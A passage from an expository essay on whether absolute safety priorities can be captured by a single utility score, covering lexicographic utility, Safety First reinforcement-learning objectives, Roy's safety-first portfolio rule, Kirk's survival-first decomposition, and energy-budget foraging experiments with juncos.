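2. Now take a higher level of safety, t. Even the uncomfortable crossing at t is better than the comfortable one at s, so u(t, 0) > u(s, 1). The whole of Iₜ therefore lies above Iₛ, and the two don't overlap.
3. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). Pick one from each. Since the intervals don't overlap, every level of safety gets a different rational.
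4. But Georg Cantor proved that the rationals fit into a single endless list, and that no such list contains every real number in a continuous range. There are too few rationals to go round, so u doesn't exist.

The proof doesn't use probabilities or expected utility. It needs a continuum of levels of safety but only two levels of comfort. The obstacle is that no mapping from the square to the line preserves the order. There are enough real numbers, since a square has exactly as many points as a line, as Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*.

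### Scores with several parts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility themselves, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), but Melvin Hausner worked out the theory in 1954. He kept completeness, transitivity and independence and dropped continuity, the axiom that absolute priority violates. For a finite set of outcomes, his theorem is that a preference relation over lotteries satisfies the three remaining axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a list of d real numbers such that

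L ⪰ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) in lexicographic order.

EU(L) is again an expected utility, but with each position in the list averaged separately. If d = 1, this is the ordinary theorem. With infinitely many outcomes, a finite list may be too short. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) uses a more general lexicographic function space, which also allows infinitely many positions.

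In the earlier gamble between 10 dollars and death, we could assign (−1, 0) to death, (0, 0) to staying at home and (0, 1) to the money. A gamble with a 999 in 1,000 chance of the money then gets (−0.001, 0.999), which is lower than (0, 0) and would still be lower if the prize were a million times larger.

An ordinary utility function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. Hausner's lists leave more open. We can shift and rescale each position, and we can also add any multiple of an earlier position to a later one, though not the reverse. If we add 50 times safety to every comfort figure, the passenger's ranking stays the same, because comfort matters only between crossings with equal safety. So the theory gives no meaning to the claim that a safe crossing is more comfortable than a dangerous one. (The passenger may of course have other evidence for it.)

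### Safety First

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which it needs exactly two. They single out one critically unsafe outcome, o†, and propose an axiom called Safety First. For any lotteries p and q that involve only safe outcomes, and any ε > 0,

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q.

Any chance of disaster, however small, thus makes a lottery worse than every lottery without one. Continuity fails, as it did for the gamble between 10 dollars and death, because no mixture of a safe lottery and o† is exactly as good as a worse safe lottery. The theorem keeps continuity for the safe outcomes and the other three axioms for all outcomes.

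Safety First compares risky lotteries only with perfectly safe ones, but independence extends it to pairs in which both are risky. If one lottery has a 2 per cent chance of disaster and another 5 per cent, we can cancel the 2 per cent they share. Only the second lottery then carries any risk, so it is worse. Lotteries therefore rank first by their probability of safety, α, and then by the value of their safe part, p. The corresponding utility is

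u = (α − 1, α·u′(p)),

where u′ is an ordinary utility function for safe lotteries. Suppose a lottery gives disaster with probability 1/3, x with probability 1/2 and y with probability 1/6, and that u′ assigns 4 to x and 8 to y. The chance of safety is 2/3. Given safety, x has a probability of 3/4 and y of 1/4, which is worth 5 on average. The lottery gets (−1/3, 10/3). Its second number is two-thirds of 5 and not 5 itself, but this is harmless, because the second numbers matter only between lotteries with the same α.

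Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events by assuming that past events don't affect the ranking of possible futures. (The exception is an event that ends the process, after which all futures are equally good.) If a non-final event e comes before a future τ, then

u(e followed by τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ)).

Here r(e) is the reward for the event and γ(e) is a positive multiplier, such as a discount factor. A safe final event gets (0, r(e)) and a disastrous one gets (−1, 0). Suppose the event has a reward of 3, there is no discounting, and the future has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and a second number of 4.5. The total is (−0.1, 0.9 · 3 + 4.5), or (−0.1, 7.2).

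The reward of 3 counts for only 2.7 because every sequence that ends in disaster gets (−1, 0), whatever came before. This makes a disaster after forty good years exactly as bad as one tomorrow. Many people would reject this, even if they agree that no benefit justifies a risk of disaster.

The agent must track two quantities, the probability of safety and the expected reward. In the paper's illustration, the agent takes four steps, and leaving certain states carries a 10 per cent risk. From one starting state, it goes left because left is safer, giving up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it goes right and collects the reward.

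Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that lexicographic problems, like ordinary ones, have a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that is best from every starting state and involves no random choices. The proof assumes that all the multipliers are below 1. Safety First fixes the safety multiplier at exactly 1, so the theorem doesn't cover that model, though the gap looks repairable for finite problems.

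Constrained optimisation, the more common approach, lacks this property. It maximises benefit subject to a limit on risk. Suppose a courier may run at most a 1 per cent risk of an accident. A bridge takes 20 minutes with a 2 per cent risk, and a road takes 60 minutes with no risk. The bridge exceeds the limit, so the best permitted policy is to toss a coin between the two, which carries a 1 per cent risk and takes 40 minutes on average. This violates independence: the road ranks above the bridge, so it should also rank above an even mixture of the two, but the mixture ranks higher. The best policy can also depend on where the trip began, since the limit covers the whole trip.

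The courier who follows Safety First takes the road. That is easier to justify than the coin toss, but this courier would take the road even if the journey took a week.

### Ties that almost never happen

If safety takes absolute priority over comfort, a passenger must choose a crossing with a 1 in 10 million risk of sinking over one with a 1.1 in 10 million risk, however miserable the safer crossing is. Estimates of risk hardly ever tie exactly, so comfort will almost never affect the ranking, even though it is officially one of the two criteria.

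Making the first criterion coarse, with only 1 for life and 0 for death, doesn't avoid this problem once chance is involved. Every difference between outcomes on that criterion would be momentous, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) show in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that the expected value of a lottery can still lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so lotteries can still differ by tiny amounts. They find the implications counter-intuitive, and it's hard to disagree. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves restrict lexicographic objectives to cases in which no trade-off is possible, and accept that such cases may be uncommon.

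Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend the person who refuses a small risk of catastrophe, but they also consider someone who refuses such risks repeatedly. A person who declines a million offers of one dollar, each with a 1 in a trillion chance of death, gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about 1 in a million. They reply that a single refusal may be reasonable even if a policy of refusing isn't. This doesn't help much here, because a rule for a whole class of situations is a policy. Treating small differences in safety as ties is more promising, but it requires deciding what counts as small.

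### Chains of small steps

Absolute priority also faces an objection that doesn't depend on risk. Derek Parfit compared a century of life of extremely high quality with an endless life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. He claimed that the century would be better for him. But we can imagine a chain of kinds of day running from the best to the drabbest, each only slightly worse than the one before. If the first kind has absolute priority over the last, then somewhere in the chain one kind must have absolute priority over the next, even though the next is only slightly worse.

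*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) distinguishes two ways one good can be superior to another. A good is strongly superior if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is weakly superior if some number of units of it is better than any number of units of the other.

Suppose no good in the chain is strongly superior to the next, and ten units of each good are always at least as good as one unit of the good above. Then ten units of the second good are at least as good as one unit of the first, a hundred units of the third are too, and so on. After six steps, a million units of the seventh good are at least as good as one unit of the first, so the first isn't strongly superior to the seventh. The same reasoning works for any finite numbers. So if the first good is strongly superior to the last, some good in the chain must be strongly superior to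 one that is only slightly worse.

The replacements rely on a kind of independence, though for collections of goods instead of lotteries. Replacing part of a collection with something at least as good must never make the collection worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show what can happen if we give this up. In their example, each additional unit of a good adds half as much value as the one before:

| Good | One unit | Two units | Limit for any number |
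|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One unit of the first good is better than any number of units of the third, because 5 exceeds 4, so the first is strongly superior to the third. But the first is not strongly superior to the second, nor the second to the third, because enough units of the second are better than one unit of the first, and enough units of the third are better than one unit of the second.

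Weak superiority does appear at the steps, since two units of the first good are worth more than any number of the second. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first good in a finite chain is even weakly superior to the last, then some good in the chain must be weakly superior to the next, with or without independence. They conclude that we should either doubt the original priority or accept that weak superiority needn't mark a radical difference in value, and that the answer may vary by subject. It's odd to say that enough pleasure of one intensity outweighs any amount of pleasure just slightly less intense, but the same claim may be less odd for goods like achievement or understanding.

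A version for risk starts from an argument of Larry Temkin's. He imagined a list of yearly incomes running from over a million dollars down to nothing, each a dollar less than the one before. For any three neighbouring incomes, it seems that some gamble between the highest and the lowest is exactly as good as the middle one. In their 2005 paper, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz repair a flaw in Temkin's proof and show where this leads. Take five outcomes, a to e, from best to worst, and suppose the gambles are all even:

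- b is as good as an even chance of a or c.
- c is as good as an even chance of b or d.
- d is as good as an even chance of c or e.

If we substitute the third gamble into the second, and the result into the first, b is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1/8 chance of e. With the full list of incomes, the person with the second-highest income accepts a tiny chance of destitution for at most one extra dollar. Anyone who gives solvency absolute priority has to refuse that chance, however small it is.

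The reply is that the claim about neighbours is false at the point in the list where an income stops being satisfactory. It isn't obviously irrational to refuse any risk of falling below that level to gain a dollar. The boundary is vague, so no step is clearly the exception and the claim looks true of each step separately, but as with the heap of sand, that doesn't make it true of all of them.

Someone has to state the boundary between regimes in advance, so a theory with regimes can't leave it vague. Any precise boundary will treat two nearly identical incomes very differently. That may be acceptable for the sake of a usable rule, but it counts against the idea that the rule describes a sharp break in value.

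### A large enough weight

The impossibility proof needed a continuum of safety levels, and real choices rarely offer one. Suppose a table of crossings gives risks in steps of 1 in 10,000 and benefits from 0 to 100. Score each crossing by

benefit − W · risk.

Reducing the risk by one step raises the score by at least W/10,000, and benefits differ by at most 100. If W is above 1,000,000, the safer crossing therefore always scores higher, and crossings with equal risk are ranked by benefit, which is the lexicographic order. In general, W has to exceed the range of benefits divided by the smallest difference in risk.

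Scores exist for many infinite sets too. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz cite a standard theorem that any complete and transitive ranking has a real-valued score if its levels are countable, meaning that they fit into a list. One can build the score by listing the levels in any order, giving the nth level on the list a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and scoring each option by the total weight of the levels below its own. A better option always scores higher, because its total includes every weight in the worse option's total plus the weight of the worse option's own level. So a passenger who states risk and comfort as decimals of any finite length can have a single score.

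The impossibility claim is weaker than its defenders sometimes suggest, but part of it holds. The weight W needed to give safety absolute priority depends on the options. If W is 1,000,001 and someone adds a crossing whose risk is lower by 1 in 10 million, the difference in safety is worth only 0.1 units of benefit, so a slightly more comfortable crossing can score higher despite its greater risk. Raising W doesn't remove the problem, because for any value of W, comfort can still outweigh a small enough difference in risk.

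The other surviving part concerns expected utility. The score built from a list ranks the options correctly, but it isn't an average of the scores of a lottery's outcomes. Under Safety First, no such average can rank the options correctly. Suppose disaster has a finite score, however low, and x and y are safe outcomes, with x better than y. If the chance of disaster is small enough, a gamble between x and disaster has a higher expected utility than y, but Safety First forbids ranking the gamble above y.

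Unbounded benefits cause problems even when outcomes are certain. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) considers an agent that must put permitted actions ahead of forbidden ones and otherwise follows its own values. If those values can vary independently and without bound, no fixed penalty or positive multiplier guarantees that the agent chooses a permitted action. We can guarantee it by compressing the values into the range between 0 and 1, keeping their order, and adding 1 to the score of each permitted action. Because permission has only two levels, every permitted action then scores above every forbidden one.

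According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), setting extreme weights by hand also makes learning require a great deal of data, without guaranteeing that the higher priorities hold. Its method instead restricts each policy update to directions that respect the higher priorities.

Absolute priority alone is a fairly weak argument against scoring, because a weight can reproduce it perfectly for any known and finite set of options. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The better argument for stating the priority as a rule is that the rule stays the same when the options change, while someone has to recalculate the weight.

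### The debate over scalar reward

Computer scientists have had much the same argument about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a numerical signal called the reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single such signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues went further, proposing that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence.

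In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected that real agents have several objectives, and that adding these up with fixed weights rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced policy always totals 4, and at least one of the others totals 5 or more. An agent that wants its lowest score to be as high as possible would choose the balanced policy, but no weights will select it. They also cited the lexicographic order as a utility that no scalar can represent, which is true with the qualifications above.

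Other researchers asked exactly which goals a reward can express. They mostly studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks have no such reward, and gave efficient algorithms for finding out which. One example is a machine that alternates between two rooms, each with a switch, and must adopt a fixed habit of pressing exactly one of the two switches. Under any Markov reward, the two acceptable habits together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones (pressing both and pressing neither), because each pair includes every action once. So the acceptable habits can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

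*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) adds a fifth axiom, about how value accumulates over time, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. A Markov reward can represent a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies all five. Absolute priorities violate one of them, continuity, so a Markov reward can't represent goals that include such priorities.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, so it can't reproduce a lexicographic order except in trivial cases. It also can't express the standard forms of risk aversion across all possible histories, which they prove for discount factors of at least 0.5. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". For any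 one known environment, some reward captures such a task, but no reward captures it in every environment unless the modal part makes no difference to the task.

These results depend on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one given policy the best, a suitable reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They prefer the stricter standard because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. That is a good reason for engineers, but it is less relevant to an agent that can reliably find the best option, since it only needs a score that is highest for that option.

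The theoretical question is now largely settled. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, list lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive goals as more expressive than Markov reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends that designers check whether their goal satisfies the five axioms before writing it as a reward. Practice has changed less. The usual method for language models, described in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), still fits one scalar reward to the judgments of many people. One alternative, *LEMUR* (2026), learns each objective's reward from a separate stream of feedback and trains a set of policies that balance the objectives differently.

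## Decisions that risk irreversible failure

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors choose the portfolio with the smallest chance of disaster, meaning a final value below a minimum they set. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) states the rule with two constraints, that the investor stays within a budget and that the portfolio's expected final value is at least that minimum.

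If returns follow a normal distribution, the safest portfolio is the one with the highest value of

(mean return − disaster level) / standard deviation.

Suppose a bond fund returns 6 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and a share fund returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 15. An investor who can't afford to lose more than 1 per cent should choose the bonds, which have a 16 per cent chance of a larger loss, compared with 19 per cent for the shares. If the investor instead needs a gain of 5 per cent to repay a debt, the shares are the better choice, because they fall short 32 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the bonds.

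Roy's rule is a form of scalar evaluation. If every outcome at or above the minimum scores 1 and every outcome below it scores 0, a portfolio's expected score is its chance of avoiding disaster. Nothing else affects the score, so the rule can't help an investor choose between two equally safe portfolios. A lexicographic order can use returns to break such ties, but it still assumes an agent who puts avoiding disaster above all else. Kirk makes the stronger claim that if failure is permanent, a well-posed evaluation of strategies has to put survival first, whatever the agent's preferences.

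### Survival and performance

Kirk studies games with absorbing failure, a state such as bankruptcy that ends the decision problem and that nobody can leave. Let T be the time of failure, with T = ∞ if failure never happens. The survival profile of a strategy σ lists its chances of lasting beyond each date:

C(σ) = (P(T > 1), P(T > 2), P(T > 3), …).

A strategy with a 10 per cent risk of failure in the first year and none afterwards has the profile (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, …). Its performance, Ũ(σ), is the expected discounted total of its payoffs, given that failure never happens. If failure is eventually certain, performance is −∞ by convention.

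The continuation–performance decomposition ranks strategies by their chance of surviving the first year. It breaks ties by the chance of surviving the second year, then each later year in the profile, and compares performance only if strategies are still tied.

This separation exists because the game specifies no payoffs after failure. Suppose a cautious business plan is worth 10 for certain, while a bold one is worth 12 with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in bankruptcy. The bold plan ranks higher if bankruptcy scores 0, with an expected value of 10.8, but lower if bankruptcy scores −20, which reduces its expected value to 8.8. Kirk regards any such score as an arbitrary addition to the game and requires a ranking that doesn't depend on it.

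I̲t isn't obvious that the score is arbitrary, though.

In the formal set-up, the game's basic structure doesn't include payoffs before or after failure, so an agent has to supply both. The owner of the business can presumably judge how bad bankruptcy would be by comparing it with gambles, as the traveller did for Bangkok. If bankruptcy scores −8, the two plans are equally good. A companion paper, *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026), instead sets all payoffs after collapse to zero.

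### What the axioms allow

The main theorem is supposed to derive the priority of survival from three axioms:

1. Failure-completion invariance: changing only the payoffs on paths that end in failure never changes the ranking.
2. Survival locality: if two strategies each have some chance of lasting forever, and the same distribution of futures given that they do, they are equally good.
3. Local expected-utility coherence: strategies with the same survival profile, and some chance of lasting forever, rank by performance.

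According to the theorem, any ranking that satisfies these axioms compares strategies first by some measure of when failure happens and then by some measure of their futures given survival. But the measure of failure could be the same for every strategy, in which case survival has no priority.

A rule that ignores the odds of survival and ranks strategies only by how they perform if they survive satisfies all three axioms. Payoffs on failed paths don't affect its ranking, it ranks strategies with the same futures given survival equally, and it ranks strategies with the same profile by performance. But it prefers a plan with a 1 per cent chance of lasting to a perfectly safe one whenever the risky plan would perform slightly better if it lasted.

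The decomposition violates survival locality. Two plans can have the same futures given survival even though one has a 99 per cent chance of lasting forever and the other has a 50 per cent chance. Survival locality counts these plans as equally good, but the decomposition ranks the safer one higher.

The axioms nearly imply the opposite of Kirk's conclusion. Suppose plan A performs better than plan B but is much more likely to fail, and a third plan, C, has A's futures given survival and B's survival profile. C is exactly as good as A by survival locality and better than B by local coherence, so A is better than B despite the risk. If such an intermediate plan is always available, performance decides every comparison between plans with any chance of lasting.

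The natural fix is to apply survival locality only to strategies with equal survival profiles, which seems to be how the proof sketch uses it. The decomposition then satisfies all three axioms, but so does a rule that adds performance to 100 times the chance of lasting forever. Under this rule, a plan with a 99 per cent chance and a performance of 10 scores 109, while a plan with a 98 per cent chance and a performance of 12 scores 110. The rule trades survival against performance at a fixed rate, which the theorem was meant to exclude.

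### The trilemma

Kirk has another argument against such trade-offs, a trilemma for evaluations that use a single real number. It concerns three requirements:

- Payoff-scale invariance: multiplying all payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the ranking.
- Continuity: if a series of strategies approaches another in both survival profile and performance, their scores approach its score.
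- Vanishing-gap priority: in a sequence of scoring rules, the later rules rank even tiny gains in survival above any difference in performance.

The claim is that no single score can meet all three and still respond to performance when survival differs slightly.

Scale invariance does exclude the rule that multiplies survival by 100, but only if the 100 stays fixed when the unit of payoff changes. If we measure payoffs in a unit four times as large, the performances of 10 and 12 become 2.5 and 3, the totals become 101.5 and 101, and the ranking reverses. But anyone who changed the unit would also change the 100 to 25, which restores the original ranking. A fixed exchange rate between survival and money has to be stated in some currency, which is no more of a problem here than it is for any other price.

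Vanishing-gap priority assumes nearly everything the argument is meant to show. It requires that, for any gap ε, all rules from some point in the sequence onwards put survival first whenever the survival chances differ by at most ε. Probabilities never differ by more than 1, so setting ε = 1 gives survival absolute priority in every comparison. The proposition that performance then becomes irrelevant restates this requirement, and its proof doesn't use scale invariance or continuity.

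Continuity conflicts with giving survival absolute priority over performance. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and a performance of 100, absolute priority ranks it below every plan in a series with a performance of 1 and survival chances of 90.1 per cent, 90.01 per cent, 90.001 per cent and so on. By continuity, a plan with a performance of 1 and a survival chance of exactly 90 per cent must then score at least as high as the plan with a performance of 100. So better performance can't raise the score even between equally safe plans. Like the proof about ferry crossings, this argument depends on arbitrarily small differences in risk.

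Kirk accepts several alternatives to the decomposition and doesn't claim that it is better. Exponential and bounded utility functions give up scale invariance, and discontinuous criteria give up continuity. Threshold rules stop prioritizing ever smaller gains in survival. For example, a firm might treat every plan that gives it at least a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the year as safe enough, and rank those plans by profit. A threshold rule is probably the most attractive option for anyone who wants regimes, since the firm uses one criterion below the threshold and another above it.

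### Large penalties and endless risk

Comparing survival profiles lexicographically also gives odd results. Suppose one strategy has the profile (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, …) and another has (0.89, 0.89, 0.89, …). The comparison ranks the first strategy higher because its chance of surviving the first year is one percentage point higher, although it will probably fail in the second year and hardly anyone who cared about survival would choose it.

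This pair is also a counterexample to the claim that the decomposition is the limit of ordinary scoring as the penalty for failure grows. Kirk subtracts M · L(σ) from a strategy's expected utility, where M is the penalty and

L(σ) = ½ · P(T ≤ 1) + ¼ · P(T ≤ 2) + ⅛ · P(T ≤ 3) + …

For the profile (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, …), L is ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.5. For (0.89, 0.89, …), it is 0.11. The larger the penalty, the more clearly the penalised score favours the second, steady strategy, while the decomposition favours the first. Different weights wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement, because under any fixed weights a small enough gain in the first year counts for less than a large loss later. One could order strategies by L itself, and the framework permits other measures of survival, but then someone has to justify the weights.

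A different problem arises when every strategy carries a risk of failure that never goes away, as is the case for most firms and all living things. If that risk is at least 0.1 per cent each year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is at most 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. Performance is then −∞ for every strategy, so it cannot affect the ranking. Two plans with the same yearly risk are tied even if one earns twice as much every year.

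In the companion paper, Kirk accepts that survival can't be guaranteed when noise can produce any signal, and instead evaluates survival over finite periods. Measuring performance given survival for a fixed period, such as 50 years, would solve the problem here too, but the game specifies neither the length of that period nor the cost of bankruptcy.

Kirk (2025) had already shown, in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, that a finite penalty is sometimes enough. In the main example, a powerful state extracts resources from a client state that can't leave the relationship and may collapse under the pressure. The theorem assumes that payoffs are bounded, that a safe action is always available, and that every unsafe action carries some minimum risk of collapse. If payoffs in a single period lie between −10 and 10 and the minimum risk is 1 per cent,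 any penalty above 2,000 makes every unsafe action worse than the safe one in that period. Taking later periods into account can require a larger penalty. A single score therefore protects survival completely, for much the same reason that a large enough weight on safety worked for a fixed table of ferry crossings.

### A bank run

Kirk illustrates the decomposition with a bank whose reserves are so low that one more withdrawal will exhaust them. A depositor can withdraw d now or wait a period at a cost of c. Those who wait get d if the bank survives and a smaller amount, ℓ, if it fails. "Weak" depositors have a higher cost of waiting than others. If q is the probability that the bank fails even though this depositor waits, a weak depositor should withdraw when

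d > (1 − q)(d − c) + q(ℓ − c).

On this account, a single weak depositor can bring down a bank by acting rationally, without any panic. If each of 50 depositors independently has a 10 per cent chance of being weak, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one is.

But multiplying out the inequality gives

q(d − ℓ) + c > 0.

Since d is larger than ℓ, withdrawing is better whenever waiting costs anything, even if the bank is certain to survive, so the depositor's beliefs about failure make no difference. Adding interest to the model fixes this. With d = 100, ℓ = 40, a waiting cost of 1 and interest of 4, waiting is worth 103 − 64q, where q is the chance of failure, so the depositor should withdraw only if q exceeds about 4.7 per cent.

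The inequality also compares ordinary expected payoffs, including one received after failure. The decomposition would lead to the opposite choice. A depositor who put the bank's survival first would wait, because withdrawing makes the bank's failure certain, while waiting leaves it some chance of surviving.

When the model includes interest, the depositor's behaviour changes abruptly at 4.7 per cent. The depositor maximises the same expected payoff on both sides of that threshold, although an observer could easily describe the behaviour as two regimes, one for sound banks and one for shaky banks.

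### The energy-budget rule

Foraging animals are a well-studied example. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food by nightfall to survive, and can have either 8 units for certain or an even chance of 12 or 4. Both options average 8. The bird should gamble, because 8 units means certain death. If it needs only 6 units, it should take the 8, because the gamble would give it a 50 per cent chance of starving.

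Scoring survival through the night as 1 and death as 0 produces both choices. The score must depend on the bird's condition at nightfall, not just on the food, because no fixed scores for 4, 8 and 12 units could make the gamble both better and worse than the sure thing.

The general version is called the energy-budget rule. As Autzen (2023), in *The two faces of risk*, sets it out, a bird starts with reserves x₀ and forages for a time T. It has two options with the same mean gain μ per unit of time but different variances, and it survives the night if its reserves at dusk exceed x_c. It should choose the less variable option if and only if

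x₀ + μT > x_c.

If gains are normally distributed, this follows from the same ratio as Roy's rule, with expected reserves at dusk in place of the mean return. A bird that expects to finish 2 units above the threshold has a 98 per cent chance of surviving if the standard deviation is 1, and 69 per cent if it is 4. For a bird that expects to finish 2 units below, the chances are 2 and 31 per cent. Roy's rule requires the expected value to be at least the disaster level, so it excludes the second bird, the one that should gamble.

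Autzen points out that economists usually use "risk" to mean the spread of outcomes, while in ordinary speech it means the possibility of harm. The hungry bird seeks risk in the economists' sense while still avoiding it in the ordinary sense, as its attitude to death never changes.

The same reasoning also casts doubt on Kirk's claim that more precise information makes collapse more likely when a group is near the level of pessimism that triggers it. Better information makes beliefs more variable, so a group that is just optimistic enough to keep going may learn something that makes it collapse. But a group that is already slightly too pessimistic could learn something that prevents its collapse, so variability would help it as it helps the hungry bird.

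The switch can be gradual. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, explain that the value of energy is a step function only at dusk. Earlier in the day it is a smooth S-shaped curve, because a bird below the threshold still has time to find food.

A single score can also produce behaviour that doesn't fit two regimes. In one example, survival is worth 5 to a bird, and survival with immediate reproduction is worth 7. The bird needs 6 units of food to survive and 10 to reproduce as well. Then 8 units for certain is worth 5, an even chance of 6 or 10 is worth 6, and an even chance of 2 or 14 is worth 3.5, so the bird should take the moderate gamble. Rufous hummingbirds have preferred intermediate variance in experiments.

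### Evidence from juncos and other animals

The first direct test, in 1980, used yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the experimenters built utility functions from the birds' choices. The functions were concave, which implies a preference for constant rewards, when the birds had plenty of energy, and convex when they were short of it.

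In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) then tested four birds of a related species. At 10 °C, a junco needs about 765 millet seeds over a ten-hour day to maintain its weight. The birds ate about 163 in the first hour and a half, leaving 602 to find. Caraco withheld food for one, two or four hours and then controlled how quickly the birds could feed. In each experiment, a bird made 25 choices between a constant reward, such as two seeds, and a variable one with the same mean, such as an even chance of none or four. Choosing either reward at least 18 times counted as a preference.

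| Energy budget | Seeds on offer, of 602 needed | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 585 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 270 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

These results match the predicted switch very well, but the simplest version of the rule doesn't quite explain them. The variable reward was never more than twice the constant one, so a bird on the negative budget could have won every gamble and still ended the day with only 540 of the 602 seeds it needed. On the positive budget, a bird that always chose the most variable reward would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling short. If only reaching 602 seeds mattered, the birds should have been almost indifferent in both cases. They may have had a preference because a slightly underfed bird loses weight before it starves, and because a junco can't know that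 the feeding rate will stay the same all day. Still, the experiment is better evidence that hunger changes attitudes to variance than that the birds were maximising their chance of reaching a threshold.

A later experiment with yellow-eyed juncos varied the temperature instead. The birds chose between four seeds and an even chance of one or seven. They preferred the gamble at 1 °C and the constant reward at 19 °C.

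Other studies give the rule much less support. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. They also note that monkeys and people often abandon a variable option after a bad outcome, which the rule never predicts because a loss leaves a hungry animal even more in need of a lucky win. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky patches when travel between patches was short. When travel was long, and conditions therefore leaner, they were indifferent to risk rather than seeking it.

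Defenders can reply that avoiding starvation isn't an animal's only goal. Autzen describes a 1991 model in which a well-fed animal with a positive energy budget should gamble, because it needs to build up enough reserves to reproduce before a predator or disease kills it. This is reasonable, but each additional goal makes the theory harder to test.

The examples of the bird that needs 10 units and the bird that needs 6 show that a change in behaviour at a boundary isn't enough evidence of a change in values. This objection to regimes holds whether or not real juncos follow the energy-budget rule, which shouldn't be cited as an established fact about animals.

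### Growth near an absorbing boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, obtain a similar result for an investor. In each period, the investor stakes a fixed fraction of their wealth on an even-money bet that wins 55 per cent of the time. The fraction that maximises long-run growth, the Kelly fraction, is 10 per cent. Suppose the process ends if wealth falls to 100 or less, leaving the investor with 10. The investor always aims to maximise the expected logarithm of final wealth.

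In the continuous-time version of the model, the best fraction is always below the Kelly fraction if the boundary is within reach, because smaller stakes make eventual ruin less likely. Over a very long horizon, the best fraction is about 8.3 per cent for an investor who starts with 739 and 6.8 per cent for one who starts with 272. By the paper's formula, the investor who starts with 272 has about a 37 per cent chance of eventual ruin when staking the full Kelly fraction, and about a 14 per cent chance when staking 6.8 per cent.

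The two investors have the same utility function and differ only in their distance from the boundary. Someone who didn't know about the boundary would think the poorer investor was more averse to risk. On the standard scale, where maximising the logarithm of wealth counts as 1, a stake of 6.8 per cent looks like a risk aversion of about 1.5. Zhang and colleagues say their model stays within expected utility theory.

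The model is simple because the investor picks one fraction at the start and can't adjust it as wealth changes. In it, caution increases smoothly as starting wealth approaches the boundary, with no point at which one rule replaces another.

The best stake also depends on how much the investor keeps after liquidation. If that amount is 90 instead of 10, the best stake close to the boundary can be higher than the Kelly fraction. Starting from about 105, an investor who stakes 22.2 per cent and loses would have about 82, but liquidation leaves 90, which reduces the loss. This can happen only if wealth can jump past the boundary, so it doesn't occur in continuous time. An investor near the boundary should therefore be unusually cautious if liquidation leaves 10 and unusually bold if it leaves 90. Failure-completion invariance, the first of Kirk's axioms, would require the same ranking of stakes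 in both cases.

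## Rankings that change with the context of choice

The investor near the liquidation boundary and the hungry bird change their behaviour but not their ranking of final results. Scoring outcomes with a single number is harder if the ranking itself changes, so that x is better than y in one context and worse in another. The context may be the menu of available options, the state of the world or of the chooser, or the reference point from which the chooser measures gains and losses.

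### Menus, states and reference points

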